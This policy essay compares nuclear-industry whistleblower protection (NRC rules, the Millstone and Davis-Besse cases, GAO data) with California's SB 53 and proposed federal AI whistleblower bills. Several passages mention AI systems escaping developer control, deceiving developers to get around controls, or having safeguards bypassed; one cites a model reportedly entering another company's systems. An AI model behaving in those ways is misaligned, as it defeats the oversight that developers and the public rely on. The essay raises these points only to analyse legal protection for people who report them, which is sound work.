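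The recovery did less for people the company had already punished. After an inquiry by the NRC's Inspector General in December 1998, the agency had a team re-examine three investigations. The NRC's *Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999) reports that the team found sufficient evidence of retaliation in two of them. In one, managers had demoted two supervisors during a 1993 reorganisation, apparently without considering them for jobs they had been doing well. In the other, managers had dismissed an engineering supervisor who reported a threat from a superior. The supervisor understood the threat to mean that the superior would fire both the supervisor and a subordinate if work on a safety system delayed the restart of Unit 2.

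The third investigation concerned three employees who were among 102 laid off in January 1996. The team did not find enough evidence to conclude that the layoffs of the three were retaliation, but it could not compare the three employees' scores with the scores of those who stayed, because those records no longer existed.

The team recommended no sanction even in the two cases it upheld, because the company seemed to have responded well to the 1996 order. That makes sense if the purpose of enforcement is to fix the workplace. But the two demoted supervisors had waited more than five years for a finding, and the team's recommendation would leave the company and its managers unpunished.

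The order was also probably not the only thing that changed the company's behaviour. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) recounts that the NRC fined the owner $2.1 million, then a record, for accumulated safety problems. The repairs and the loss of revenue while the reactors were shut nearly bankrupted it. The company also replaced key managers, and a separate NRC order required an independent check of the plant's design. Millstone therefore shows that an order of this kind can help to improve a workplace when the company cannot earn money until it complies. It is much weaker evidence of what the same order would achieve at a company that is still operating, as an AI developer normally would be.

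### Davis-Besse

In February 2002, workers at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found severe corrosion in the reactor vessel head, the lid of the steel vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. The policy statement had been in force for almost six years, but it had not ensured that someone raised the problem and managers acted on it before the damage became serious.

The NRC concluded that management and human performance failings had contributed to the damage. By late 2003, the company had replaced the head and finished the other repairs, but the NRC would not let the reactor run because the company had not made enough progress on its safety culture, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*. The plant stayed shut until spring 2004. In an inspection report that February, the NRC (2004) reviewed the company's methods for monitoring its safety culture, its safety-conscious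 work environment and its employee concerns program.

An outside firm surveyed the workforce for the owner and found that 70 percent felt free to raise concerns with management. The Union of Concerned Scientists compared this with a survey of the NRC's own staff, in which 69 percent were willing to use the agency's formal procedures for dissent. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an agency can enforce a speak-up policy on others without having solved the problem among its own staff.

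The working environment took longer to fix than the reactor. A year after the restart, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary was still promising the NRC that it would review the employee concerns program's place in the organisation, remind employees that the program existed, and survey them again.

Davis-Besse also shows that complaint counts can be a poor guide to conditions at a plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #15* lists whistleblower "hits" by employer. The Tennessee Valley Authority, where the NRC repeatedly found retaliation, has by far the most, with 142, while FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, has four. These are raw counts for companies of very different sizes, but nobody could have used them to identify Davis-Besse as a problem plant.

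After the corrosion came to light, the NRC took additional steps in its routine oversight of reactors, as it explains in *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. ISHN's *More safety culture problems in nuke industry* (2005) reported that the Salem and Hope Creek reactors in New Jersey, which had a different owner, also lacked a safety-conscious work environment.

### What happens to complaints

Most of the figures on individual complaints come from *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997), a report by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report first summarises earlier reviews. In July 1993, the NRC's Inspector General reported that employees who had raised concerns thought the agency did little to protect them. A second report that December found the NRC mostly reacted to complaints and did not assess working environments until something had gone seriously wrong. NUREG-1499,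 the January 1994 report that led to the policy statement, drew on evidence from employees, companies and the public, and concluded that the NRC and the Labor Department, as they then operated, did not protect employees sufficiently.

The worst delays were at the Labor Department. Its Inspector General called the office that prepared the Secretary's final decisions a "burial ground" for cases. The 26 oldest cases had waited there an average of seven and a half years.

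The GAO analysed nuclear cases that passed through each stage of the Labor Department's process between October 1993 and June 1996. It also interviewed ten employees who had filed complaints, eight lawyers, and officials from three companies that had faced many complaints. The "proposed limit" below is the deadline the NRC wanted Congress to adopt for each stage.

| Stage at the Labor Department | Cases | Average time | Proposed limit | Within that limit | Settled |
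|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First investigation | 164 | 128 days | 120 days | 62% | 22 |
| Administrative law judge | 118 | 271 days | 240 days | 56% | 49 |
| Secretary's final decision | 217 | 3.3 years in 1994, 1.3 years in 1996 | 90 days | 27% | 74 |

The first row averages about 60 investigations a year, for an industry with more than 100 reactors and thousands of other licensees. The department met the 30-day legal deadline for this stage in 16 percent of cases. The GAO could not calculate how long a complaint took from start to finish because the department's offices kept separate databases that did not match.

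Delays were easing by the time the GAO published its report. The Labor Department had cleared its backlog, and an official put the average wait for a final decision at about four months in December 1996. The NRC had begun investigating serious cases itself without waiting for the department. Earlier delays had sometimes prevented the NRC from imposing a penalty, because the government must do so within five years of the violation.

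According to the GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1997), the NRC's Office of Investigations closed 106 retaliation cases in fiscal year 1996 and found no retaliation in 96, a confirmation rate of about 9 percent. Most of the industry managers the GAO interviewed thought that few complaints were legitimate, which would explain the low rate. But retaliation is also hard to prove, and in its review of the Millstone cases the NRC found uncertainty within the agency about whether it needed stronger evidence to act against a manager than against a company. At the Labor Department, settlements accounted for about 40 percent of the judges' decisions and a third of the Secretary's, and a settled case normally ends without a finding either way. Nobody has measured the true share of justified complaints, and it could be well above 9 percent.

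Critics also point out that most of the burden falls on the employee. Some cases lasted more than five years, during which the employee might be out of work and paying a lawyer. The NUREG-1499 team wanted the Labor Department to defend its own findings when an employer appealed, so that employees would not have to fight alone. The department agreed in principle but, because of the cost, would do so only in selected cases. Employees also told the GAO that the maximum penalty, then $100,000 a day, did not deter companies. Some interviewees said that only shutting down a plant had any effect, and others thought bad publicity worked better than a fine.

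These figures are almost thirty years old and cover the regime's early years, so legislators cannot use them to judge how quickly it handles complaints today.

### The industry's objections

For its second report, the GAO interviewed officials from companies that ran 52 of the country's 110 nuclear generating units. The officials supported the aim of protecting whistleblowers, but those with recent experience of the process disliked nearly everything about how it worked. The others had few complaints about it.

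They agreed with the employees about delay. They also objected to answering two agencies about the same events, and said that an accused manager might not learn for years that the NRC had dropped the matter. NRC staff accepted that investigations could be lengthy and that they did not normally write to each person they had investigated. The staff expected the company to pass on the news.

One industry objection was that the NRC's penalties discourage companies from involving senior managers in retaliation disputes. The NRC wants senior managers to take part, but it treats retaliation by a senior executive as more serious than retaliation by a first-line supervisor. A company that involves senior managers and gets the decision wrong therefore faces a heavier penalty than if it had left the same decision to the supervisor. An AI law that graded penalties by seniority would create the same incentive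 unless it gave credit for a genuine review.

The officials also said that some employees filed complaints to avoid layoffs or to negotiate a payout. Neither they nor the Nuclear Energy Institute could say how often this happened, and both the NRC and the Labor Department denied that abuse was widespread. Such abuse surely happens sometimes, but without figures it is a weak reason to reduce protection for everyone.

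A broader complaint was that the NRC had overstepped its authority by trying to tell managers how to build a safety-conscious environment. The industry believed that it already had an effective safety culture and that the agency was reacting to a few isolated cases. The premise that culture comes from management is sound, and every review of Millstone traced the trouble to management. But Millstone's managers had known about the trouble since 1991 and still had not corrected it when the NRC stepped in. Davis-Besse, five years after these interviews, made it harder to argue that the industry could be left to manage its own culture.

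### What nobody can infer from the record

The policy statement took effect for every licensee on the same day in 1996, so there are no similar plants without it to compare against. The NUREG-1499 team had recommended surveying employees at nuclear plants, but the NRC decided against it, partly because of the cost, so nobody knows what share of nuclear workers felt able to raise safety concerns before the policy or how that share changed afterwards.

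The plants that received the closest attention also had the worst problems. Some improvement was likely at Millstone whatever the NRC did, because conditions were so bad that the owner had to change its managers. With so few cases, the effect of the oversight cannot be separated from the effects of new managers, extra staff and financial pressure. Little Harbor remarked on the "extraordinary level of resources" that the owner was devoting to the working environment.

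The evidence of a link to safety is weaker still. Substantiated concerns show that employees noticed real problems, but not how many accidents the company avoided by hearing about them. Proponents of a similar regime for AI could reasonably cite Millstone as evidence that a badly damaged workplace can recover under intense outside supervision. There is much less evidence that a written expectation prevents such damage, and Davis-Besse is evidence against it. Legislators could do better than the NRC did by requiring a survey of AI companies' employees before any new duty takes effect.

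### What remains in force in late 2026

The NRC is now rewriting much of its rulebook. Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, directed it to overhaul its structure, culture and regulations to speed up the deployment of nuclear power. A year later, the NRC (2026) described "sweeping regulatory reforms" and an agency restructured for speed without sacrificing safety. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) mentions recent overhauls of the reactor oversight program and of the Differing Views Program, through which NRC staff can dissent from the agency's decisions.

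The NRC has also lost some of its independence. Executive Order 14215, issued in February 2025, extended White House review of significant draft rules to independent agencies. A proposed rule that the NRC (2026) published on 2 April has a section on that review.

Neither order can repeal Section 211, the law that gives employees their remedy through the Labor Department, because only Congress can repeal a statute. The NRC's ban on retaliation, section 50.7, is more vulnerable because it is a regulation. It was still in the federal code in July 2026, four months before the revised rules were due. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists a proposal on microreactors that involves Parts 30, 40, 50 and 70 of the code, all of which contain bans on retaliation. Those parts also cover many other subjects, so their listing is not evidence that the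 bans will change.

On 1 July the NRC unveiled a further proposal to revise reactor licensing, with a 45-day comment period to follow, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised the wider program, arguing in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* that the planned security rules would save reactor owners money at the expense of protection against attack.

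The 1996 policy statement has the least legal protection, because the Commission can withdraw it without following the procedure for changing a rule. The NRC's website still presents it as the agency's expectation, and a 2025 NRC procedure tells inspectors assessing a plant's safety culture to obtain its past assessments of the safety-conscious work environment. How much weight inspectors will give those documents under the new oversight program is harder to predict. A legislature that wanted an AI regime to survive a change of government would have to put the expectation, as well as the ban on retaliation, into a statute.

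## Deciding whose concerns are protected, and which concerns

A law against retaliation has to specify which reports it covers and who may make them. The NRC's rule does this without describing any hazards, because it refers to a large body of existing nuclear law. Legislators writing AI laws have very little existing law to refer to, so they have tried defining the covered reports by a list of catastrophes, a general standard of danger, or the safety promises that AI companies publish.

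### What nuclear protection attaches to

Section 50.7 protects acts that generally relate to administering or enforcing a requirement under the Atomic Energy Act or the Energy Reorganization Act. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, an employee need only give information about an "alleged" violation of either statute or a "possible" violation of a requirement made under them. A technician who reports a weld as faulty is protected even if an inspector later finds it sound.

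Section 50.7 protects only concerns that fall within the NRC's jurisdiction. Its clause on gag agreements refers to potential violations and "other matters within NRC's regulatory responsibilities". A reactor employee who complains about unequal pay may have a good claim under another law, but not under section 50.7.

This works because nuclear requirements are so numerous that an employee worried about a reactor can usually find one relevant to the concern. The section after 50.7 lists 37 sections and 14 appendices that require companies to keep or submit information, and those are only the record-keeping and reporting duties in one part of the code.

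Section 50.9 also requires a licensee to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information as having a significant implication for public health and safety. Failing to do so is a violation that an employee can report, even if no technical rule mentions the danger. However, a company that never identifies the information as significant does not breach this duty.

California places less of this burden on AI companies. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the AI law research group LawAI, notes that a developer does not have to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must, however, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Otherwise the law relies on employees to report such dangers.

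### SB 53: which dangers and which breaches

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects employees who report certain dangers or report that a developer has broken the act. It protects a report of danger only if the employee has reasonable cause to think that a catastrophic risk from the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

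- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from combining the model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

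LawAI criticises nearly every part of this definition. A risk of 49 deaths is too small to count. A model that threatens hundreds of people separately, at different times, may fall outside the definition because there is no single incident. A cyberattack directed by a human does not count, whatever its scale. *Senate Bill No. 53* also leaves out conventional explosives. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* had pointed out the same gap in an early draft of the bill. That draft set the casualty threshold at 100 people and protected contractors as well as employees. The legislature later halved the threshold but removed the protection for contractors.

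An employee who reports a breach of the act does not have to foresee a catastrophe. A large developer must comply with its own published safety framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. No frontier developer, large or small, may make such statements about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk, although the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

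An employee can therefore tell the authorities that the company has misrepresented its test results or hidden an incident. LawAI considers the larger number of reportable safety issues the law's major success. I think that is right, because a false statement is much easier to recognise than a foreseeable billion-dollar loss.

The incident duty is narrow and covers only four categories. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

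### SB 53: which employees

SB 53 protects employees who report a danger only if they are "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Other employees rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law. An accountant at a large developer is therefore protected when reporting that the company has ignored its safety framework, but has no clear protection for reporting a danger that involves no violation of law.

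It is unclear exactly which employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. LawAI thinks a court could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. The broad reading has some support because SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, and the definition in the whistleblower chapter also counts theft of weights that causes only property loss. A security engineer who guards against such theft therefore has a reasonable argument for being covered. But only a court can settle the question, and the engineer will probably have lost the job by then.

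Coverage also depends on whether the employer is a frontier developer, which is determined by how much computing power it used for training. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI from public information as having passed the threshold, and only OpenAI as a large developer. More companies have probably passed the threshold since. An employee who does not know how much computing power the company used for training may be unable to tell which duties it has.

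### The federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, uses broader categories. It would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

An AI security vulnerability is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or other means. Emerging technology means systems that match or exceed the state of the art at the time. The employee does not have to show that a theft took place or how much harm it would cause.

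The term "AI violation" covers any violation of federal law that is related to AI or committed while developing, deploying or using it. Read literally, that might include filing a false tax return during a training run. The term also covers a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill does not set a minimum number of deaths or list how the harm must happen. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" wording for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

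The bill also applies to far more employers than SB 53 does. It covers anyone in commerce who pays for a person's work, and its definition of AI excludes only common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. It could protect a nurse who reported a dangerous diagnostic system as well as a researcher at OpenAI. That breadth seems sensible for a whistleblower law, but an agency enforcing it would need to know about much more than frontier models.

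The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, is narrower on its face. It limits "AI violation" to violations of federal law, or of related rules, connected with developing, deploying or operating AI. The definition does not mention dangers, and the draft drops the category of security vulnerabilities.

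However, the draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. One of those paragraphs contains the "substantial and specific danger" standard, so the draft still includes that standard by cross-reference. This is an unreliable way to protect a software engineer, because a court would have to decide how provisions written for government staff apply to a private company, and few engineers reading the bill would notice the protection.

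The drafting matters more because the same text would, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53 among the state laws that the draft would "federalize". If California's whistleblower chapter also stopped applying, safety staff there would lose an explicit protection and have only a cross-reference in its place.

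### What the employee has to believe

SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe", and both federal texts protect conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" falls within their definitions. In practice, the employee must sincerely hold the belief, and a sensible person in the same position must be able to share it based on the available facts. The belief need not be correct. Suppose a tester reports that a model gives workable instructions for making a toxin, and a biologist later discovers that one step would fail. The tester is still protected because they had good grounds for the belief. Someone who passed on a rumour without checking it would be in a weaker position.

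Illinois's general whistleblower law requires less. According to LawAI, it protects any employee with a "good faith belief" that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. The belief must be sincere, but the employee does not have to show that it was reasonable.

The content of the belief probably matters more than the choice between these phrases. A nuclear worker only needs to think that a violation is possible. An AI worker who reports a danger under SB 53 needs grounds to believe that a model could do one of the things the law lists, and that a single incident could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI fears that the difficulty of judging this will deter people from reporting. The fear is well founded, since an employee can hardly estimate how many people an unreleased model might kill.

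Under SB 53, a covered employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous internal reporting process, but needs reasonable cause to be protected by the ban on retaliation. As LawAI points out, someone could use the process as intended, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under that ban when the company punishes them.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that with those words in the law, an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and a company could defeat the claim by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

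The bill's reasonable-belief wording weakens this objection somewhat, because it would protect an employee who reasonably but wrongly thought the company's response was inadequate. But the objection remains strong for an employee who reports a danger on the day it comes to light. The company has not yet had time to respond, so its response cannot yet be called inadequate, and the employee who reports fastest may have the least protection. Deleting the words about the company's response would solve this, and companies would lose little, because they could still argue that there was no substantial danger.

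### Four concerns under three sets of rules

Four hypothetical cases show how much depends on these definitions. In each, an employee of a large developer reports a problem to a manager or an appropriate authority, and the company fires the employee for it.

The table's nuclear column assumes an AI regulator with a rule like section 50.7, responsibility for catastrophic risks, and some binding technical rules, including one on isolating test systems.

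| Concern | Section 50.7's logic | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test environment is wrongly connected to the internet | Protected | Any employee, if the company's framework promises isolation; otherwise only covered employees who can reasonably foresee a catastrophe | Probably protected |
| A model could help make a bioweapon, but no rule is broken | Doubtful | Covered employees only | Protected if the company has not responded appropriately |
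| The company breaches its own safety framework | Protected if the framework is binding | Any employee | Not protected on that ground alone |
| A rushed product is likely to harm minors | Not protected | Not protected, unless the product breaks another law | Possibly protected |

Suppose an engineer finds a live internet connection in a supposedly isolated system where colleagues are testing how well an unreleased model can hack. Nothing has happened yet. If a rule required isolation, this would be an ordinary possible violation, which the nuclear approach handles easily. Under SB 53, the easiest argument for protecting the engineer is that the company's framework promised isolation. Without such a promise, a covered employee would need grounds to foresee something like a billion-dollar cyberattack, which may be reasonable for a very capable model but not for a weaker one.

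Suppose the model then escapes and enters another company's systems, as an OpenAI model did in the Hugging Face case. If nobody is hurt, the developer may still have no incident to report to California, and so no breach for an employee to reveal. The Great American AI Act draft would close this gap by counting loss of control, or a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, as a critical safety incident even without harm.

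The federal whistleblower bill covers the connection as a security vulnerability if an outsider could use it to steal the model. The risk of a model attacking systems outside the company does not involve theft of AI technology, so the bill would cover it only if it qualified as a substantial and specific danger.

Suppose internal tests show that a user can, with some effort, get around a model's safeguards and obtain expert help with a biological weapon. The company's framework permits the release, and the company releases the model. LawAI used a similar example to argue for protecting reports of dangers that break no law. The danger fits SB 53's list of catastrophes well, but the law protects only covered employees who report it. A product manager who read the same test results would have no clear protection.

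A word-for-word copy of section 50.7 would fail AI workers when the danger they want to report violates no rule. If companies had a duty like the one in section 50.9 to notify the regulator of dangers they recognise, an employee could report that the company had kept such a danger secret. But once the company had notified the regulator, the employee would have no violation to allege. Section 50.7 does protect testimony to Congress about a proposed provision of the nuclear statutes, so an employee could at least testify that the law should change.

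If a company's safety framework requires an outside assessment before each release and managers skip one to meet a deadline, the company violates SB 53, and any employee may report it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover only violations of federal law, and no federal law requires a company to follow its framework. Gitau and colleagues find it odd that a federal whistleblower statute would protect less than some states already do, and they want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. The draft Great American AI Act would avoid the problem by making the safety plan binding under federal law in the same text as its whistleblower protections.

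**The product for minors.** A company rushes out a chatbot for teenagers even though its testers found that it sometimes encourages self-harm. The likely injuries would be separate incidents, and none would happen in a way SB 53 lists. An employee could still report any breach of child-protection or consumer law under California's general statute. The federal bill offers more protection, because test results about an identifiable group of users might well show a substantial and specific danger to public health.

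The case is realistic. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch and warning about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to these concerns.

The nuclear approach protects this employee only if the regulator's responsibilities include child safety. If a legislature created an AI regulator solely for catastrophic risks, it would also limit what employees could safely report, perhaps without meaning to.

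### Contractors, outside evaluators and former staff

Nuclear law protects more than the licence holder's own employees. The NRC bans retaliation by contractors as well as licensees, and it also holds licensees responsible for their contractors. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Nuclear Whistleblowers FAQ*, section 211 also covers federal employees at the NRC and the Department of Energy.

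SB 53 covers only employees. LawAI regards this as a serious weakness because AI companies often rely on contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that they count as an employee, but contractors should not have to depend on that when deciding whether to report a danger.

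Both federal texts cover independent contractors and former staff. The bill before the U.S. Congress forbids retaliation in the terms of "employment or post-employment" and names blacklisting. This is broader than section 50.7, which refers to "an employee" and does not mention people who have left. The addition is worthwhile for AI because someone who resigns over a safety concern may need protection most when they look for their next job in a small industry.

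Outside evaluators are harder to cover. Many are employed by independent organisations that test a model before its release, sometimes without payment from the developer. They may see that a developer has reported only favourable results or designed a test to understate what the model can do. But as Gitau and colleagues explain, these evaluators have no employment relationship with the developer. The federal bill would bar their own employer from punishing them, but it might leave the developer free to do so.

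The NRC's contractor rule would solve only part of this. It was designed for cases where a contractor punishes its own worker and the licensee fails to prevent it. An AI version could hold a developer responsible if a testing organisation dismissed a researcher to keep the developer happy. But the developer could also cut off the whole organisation's access to the developer's models. A rule that protects employees would not prevent this, because the organisation is not an employee.

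Gitau and colleagues propose protecting any "person", including an organisation, that has access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. They would also widen "employer" to include any entity that can influence the person's work through a contract. Developers could fairly object that they must be able to stop working with a careless or incompetent evaluator, so the protection should apply only where the evaluator lost access because of the report, as with any dismissal.

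A narrow definition of "employee" has left whistleblowers unprotected before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. According to Gitau and colleagues, more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act were dismissed, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors. AI legislators could avoid a similar gap by including evaluators from the start.

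### How broad the protection should be

The argument for a broad definition of protected concerns is that AI develops faster than the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, compare AI with Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts took years to decide whether Napster's practices were legal, and by then other sites were using slightly different technology. If the law protects only reports of violations, employees who report dangers that legislators have not yet considered are unprotected. The signatories of the right-to-warn letter made the same complaint about existing law.

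Bullock and Arnold illustrate this with a model that a user could talk into carrying out cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to evade, misrepresents its test results and releases the model. When they wrote this in June 2025, it was doubtful that an employee who reported this to the government would have had any protection.

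SB 53, which became law three months later, does not clearly protect the employee. The damage is far below $1 billion, a human attacker directs the model, and the ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk or the company's framework. The employee's best argument would rely on any promise about cyberattacks in that framework.

One reason employers have to want a narrower definition is trade secrecy. If a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Limiting who may receive a report solves most of that problem without limiting which dangers count. A narrower definition might also improve the quality of reports. LawAI accepts that the people responsible for critical safety incidents are likely to be well placed to judge the risks. But people in other jobs also notice dangers, and a company could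 keep the number of covered employees small by assigning those responsibilities to only a few people.

A more difficult worry is that a broad law would protect mere disagreement about policy. Many people who work on advanced AI have strong opinions about whether their employer should build it at all. An employee who lost an argument about a release date might call the decision a danger to the public and then claim that any later dismissal was retaliation.

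A specific concern is a report that someone can check, such as "The model helped our testers with a dangerous pathogen, and we bypassed the new filter in an hour," rather than an opinion about strategy, such as "We are moving too fast." An employee who makes such a report is still disagreeing with management, but an outsider can examine the facts behind the disagreement.

Protection also does not give employees a veto over company decisions. Section 50.7 lets a company discipline someone for legitimate reasons, and an AI company could still hear a concern, reject it and release the model. Nuclear employees did not overwhelm the Labor Department with complaints, either. It completed only about 60 initial investigations a year in the mid-1990s. The comparison with AI is imperfect because nuclear employees could cite written rules, which helped to distinguish safety issues from grievances.

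Bullock and Arnold expect that the standard would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. For example, a researcher might have results from small models suggesting that a training method teaches AI systems to hide their aims. The evidence is thin and the harm may be years away, but a company's safety staff should be discussing this kind of concern.

One solution would be a law that protects any safety concern an employee raises internally in good faith, and applies the "substantial and specific danger" test only to reports to the government. Trade secrecy is a weak objection when the information stays with colleagues who are allowed to see it, and a manager who hears a speculative concern can disagree with it. This approach would also be closer to the NRC's policy, under which concerns are welcome even if they turn out to be trivial or mistaken. The federal texts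 apply the same definitions to both kinds of report.

### Safety frameworks as a substitute rulebook

Nuclear industry employees can point to a written requirement, and published safety frameworks could give AI employees something similar. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also cover outside assessments, the security of model weights, incident response, and the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must follow its framework, so each clear commitment becomes a rule, and an employee can tell when the company breaks it.

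An applicant for a reactor licence also writes its own safety analysis, but the NRC reviews that analysis before the plant may operate. Under SB 53, no official has to approve an AI company's framework.

Without approval of its framework, the company decides how much its employees can report. Any employee can recognise a breach of a promise to test dangerous models only on systems with no internet connection, but almost nobody can recognise a breach of a promise to use "appropriate isolation measures". SB 53 makes companies liable for breaking their frameworks but sets few standards for how precise the commitments must be, so a cautious lawyer will recommend the vaguer wording. Over time, the law could therefore make these commitments less precise.

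A company can also change the document. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so the public version may be out of date for up to a month. An employee who relied on that version should still have reasonable cause to report a breach. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from the published text, which can leave staff unable to check some commitments. A legislature could easily fix this by requiring developers to show employees the full, current version of every part that affects their work.

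Federal proposals would partly fix the quality of the commitments. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July version, would require a Commerce Department official to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. Large developers would have to comply with their frameworks and hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. The bill defines large developers as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. If Congress passed both this bill and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, breaching a framework would violate federal law, and the whistleblower act would cover reports of the breach.

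Minimum requirements would help employees most if they were concrete, such as a named test before release, a limit on who can access the weights, or a ban on connecting certain test systems to the internet. The FRONTIER Act's overall standard would help them little. For the very largest developers, outside assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and likelihood of both. Competent people could disagree about that indefinitely, so a company could call almost any employee's objection a policy disagreement.

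Even a precise framework covers only anticipated hazards, and SB 53 requires it to address only catastrophic risks. Such a framework would help the engineer who found the internet connection but not the tester worried about teenagers. Frameworks can do much of what technical rules do in nuclear law, provided a regulator sets their minimum content. A law would still need separate protection for concerns about serious dangers that no framework mentions, covering every employee, contractor and evaluator in a position to notice them.

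## Setting up channels for raising concerns

Employees also need someone to take a concern to. The AI employees behind the open letter of June 2024 had almost nobody to go to outside their companies, and legislators have so far adopted only part of the remedy the employees proposed.

### The right-to-warn letter

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 June. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'* counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees among them. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) noted endorsements from the computer scientists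 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda was the only current employee of an AI company to sign openly.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities of their systems and the weakness of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could fill that gap, but confidentiality agreements stood in the way and ordinary whistleblower law focused on illegal activity. They asked companies for four commitments:

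- not to ban criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with financial benefits they have already earned;
- to provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

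OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff, but this met only part of the request because a company hotline does not reach a regulator or an independent organisation.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it before going public. Until then, they wanted to keep the right to go public immediately. This gives companies a reason to build the process, but the signatories did not define "adequate" or say how long an employee must wait before concluding that the process has failed.

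The "verifiably" requirement is also hard to meet, because employees would have to be able to check that the company could not trace a report. That probably requires software run by someone outside the company. Among the recipients, a board can overrule managers and a regulator can demand evidence, but either may need the independent organisation to explain whether a concern is technically sound.

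### Channels inside a nuclear company

Nuclear workers normally raise concerns inside the company first. A technician who finds a cracked pipe support can tell a supervisor or enter the fault in the corrective action program, a formal system that tracks each issue from first report to resolution. In its 2005 guidance, the NRC suggests placing paper forms or terminals around the site and letting people write reports during working hours.

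Staff then screen the report. They may ask whether the equipment can still do its job and whether the company must notify the NRC. They rank the fault mainly by its importance for safety, which determines how quickly and thoroughly the company investigates. For a serious fault, investigators should find the underlying cause and check whether the same problem exists elsewhere in the plant.

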